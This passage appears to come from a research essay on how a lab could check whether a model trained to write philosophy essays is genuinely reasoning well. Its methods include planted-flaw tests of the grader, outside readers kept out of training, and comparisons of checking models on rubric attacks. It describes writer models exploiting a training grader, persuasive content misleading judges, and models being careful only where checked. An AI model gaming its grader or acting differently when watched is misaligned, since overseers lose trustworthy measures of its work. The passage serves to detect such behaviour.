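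Explanations that used deliberate persuasion techniques were no more misleading on average than plain ones, so a lab that searched its essays for flattery or emotional appeals could miss most of what misleads the grader. Testing the grader with planted flaws doesn't require knowing which feature of an essay misled it. The same test could also show whether objections from a critic like the one in the mathematics experiment make the grader reject more flawed essays without rejecting more sound ones.

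The mistakes have to be hard enough to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) inserted 100 errors into ten psychology papers, but the first version was too easy for models. Deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how the study calculated its main measure, made better errors. The benchmark didn't count false alarms, so a reviewer that objected to everything could do well on it. The example includes 100 sound essays to prevent that.

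Planted mistakes may also look different from real ones. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had models insert contradictions into 257 AI conference papers. In a sample of 50, human raters thought 34% didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences, so a reader could notice the poor fit without noticing the mistake. *FLAWS* (2025) found that errors inserted by GPT-5 were generally harder to spot than those inserted by Gemini 2.5 Pro, though not every inserted error was guaranteed to be a real one.

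Having the writer turn arguments into essays would smooth over awkward transitions, but the writer might also repair the flaw. A repair would be a good sign about the writer's reasoning, so a philosopher should check each essay and count repairs separately. *Tampered ML* (2026) pairs each machine-learning research proposal with a tampered version and a written description of the flaw. A similar description would let the lab check whether the grader rejected an essay for the right reason.

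The test covers only the kinds of flaw that people thought to plant. During training, a writer might discover another kind that the grader never notices, and the acceptance rate for planted flaws wouldn't change.

### Readers kept out of training

A reader whose judgments aren't part of the reward might catch such a flaw. Even with rubric dropout, the writer eventually earns rewards on every criterion, but it never learns an outside reader's standards. Models from other companies are the cheapest outside readers. The philosophy judge trained on Cooper's ratings could also work, as long as nobody trains the writer against it.

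The number of attacks counted as successful depends heavily on which model checks for dishonesty. Qin and colleagues took 45 attacks on Opus 5's rubrics, kept the answers and scores fixed, and changed only the checking model. Opus 5 counted 15 successful attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash counted 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol counted 34. The other two models also flagged all 15 that Opus 5 did. The team couldn't tell which model was the most accurate, partly because all three relied on the same certificates.

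A lab should therefore use several outside models and watch how their verdicts change during training, since any one model's error rate is unreliable. If the training grader's scores rise but the outside models' scores don't, the writer is probably exploiting that grader. If all the scores rise, the writer may still be exploiting a weakness the models share. In the experiment with images, plausible explanations made 12 of 14 judges from five model families more willing to accept answers.

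Philosophers are the better outside readers, but they need much longer than the three minutes Wen's readers had. A philosopher with an hour could write out the argument in numbered steps, look up the quotations and look for a counterexample. The lab could ask for one mark after a first reading and another at the end of the hour. If training has made the essays more convincing than they deserve, the second mark should fall further below the first than it did before training. If the essays are better, the second mark should stay close to the first.

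If three philosophers each spent an hour on each of 200 essays, this would take 600 hours. A lab could do that before and after a training run but not at every step. Several philosophers have to read each essay because they would disagree, as Drucker and Mahowald's raters did over much simpler questions. They may recognise a model's style even when nobody tells them who wrote each essay. An hour may not be enough, since philosophers sometimes take years to find what is wrong with a published argument.

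### Whether skills on checkable questions carry over

The most serious objection to relying on checkable tasks is that philosophy may have its own kinds of sophistry. A writer could choose a thought experiment whose details subtly bias the reader's intuition, or make a controversial premise seem like common sense. Logic puzzles contain nothing similar, so a writer could do well on them and still mislead readers about free will. A developer also can't easily train a detector for these tricks, because people would have to agree on which example arguments are manipulative.

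One reply is that people seem to have transferred general reasoning skills from areas where mistakes have consequences to philosophy, where they don't. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for finding food and allies, not for analysing free will, yet humans are much better at philosophy than chimpanzees. This is some evidence of transfer, but it doesn't show how much to expect from a language model. Selection may also have favoured people who were good at winning arguments, which is the skill a lab would want to tell apart from reasoning.

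More direct evidence is mixed. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) compared models trained to reason at length with ordinary ones on short inferences. Logic and everyday judgment usually agree about these, but not always. For example, "it's raining or the moon is made of cheese" follows logically from "it's raining", but hardly anyone would accept that inference in conversation. The reasoning models did well when logic and everyday judgment agreed and much worse when they didn't. Ordinary models that wrote out their steps often did better than the reasoning models when the two disagreed, even when both models came from the same base model. This is a concern for short inferences, but nobody has shown that it applies to essays.

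The objection weakens a good result more than a bad one. If training lowers the share of valid arguments, or makes the writer claim to prove things that don't follow, its philosophy has got worse whether or not the result transfers. But if these measures improve, the writer may have learned to be careful only where someone can check.
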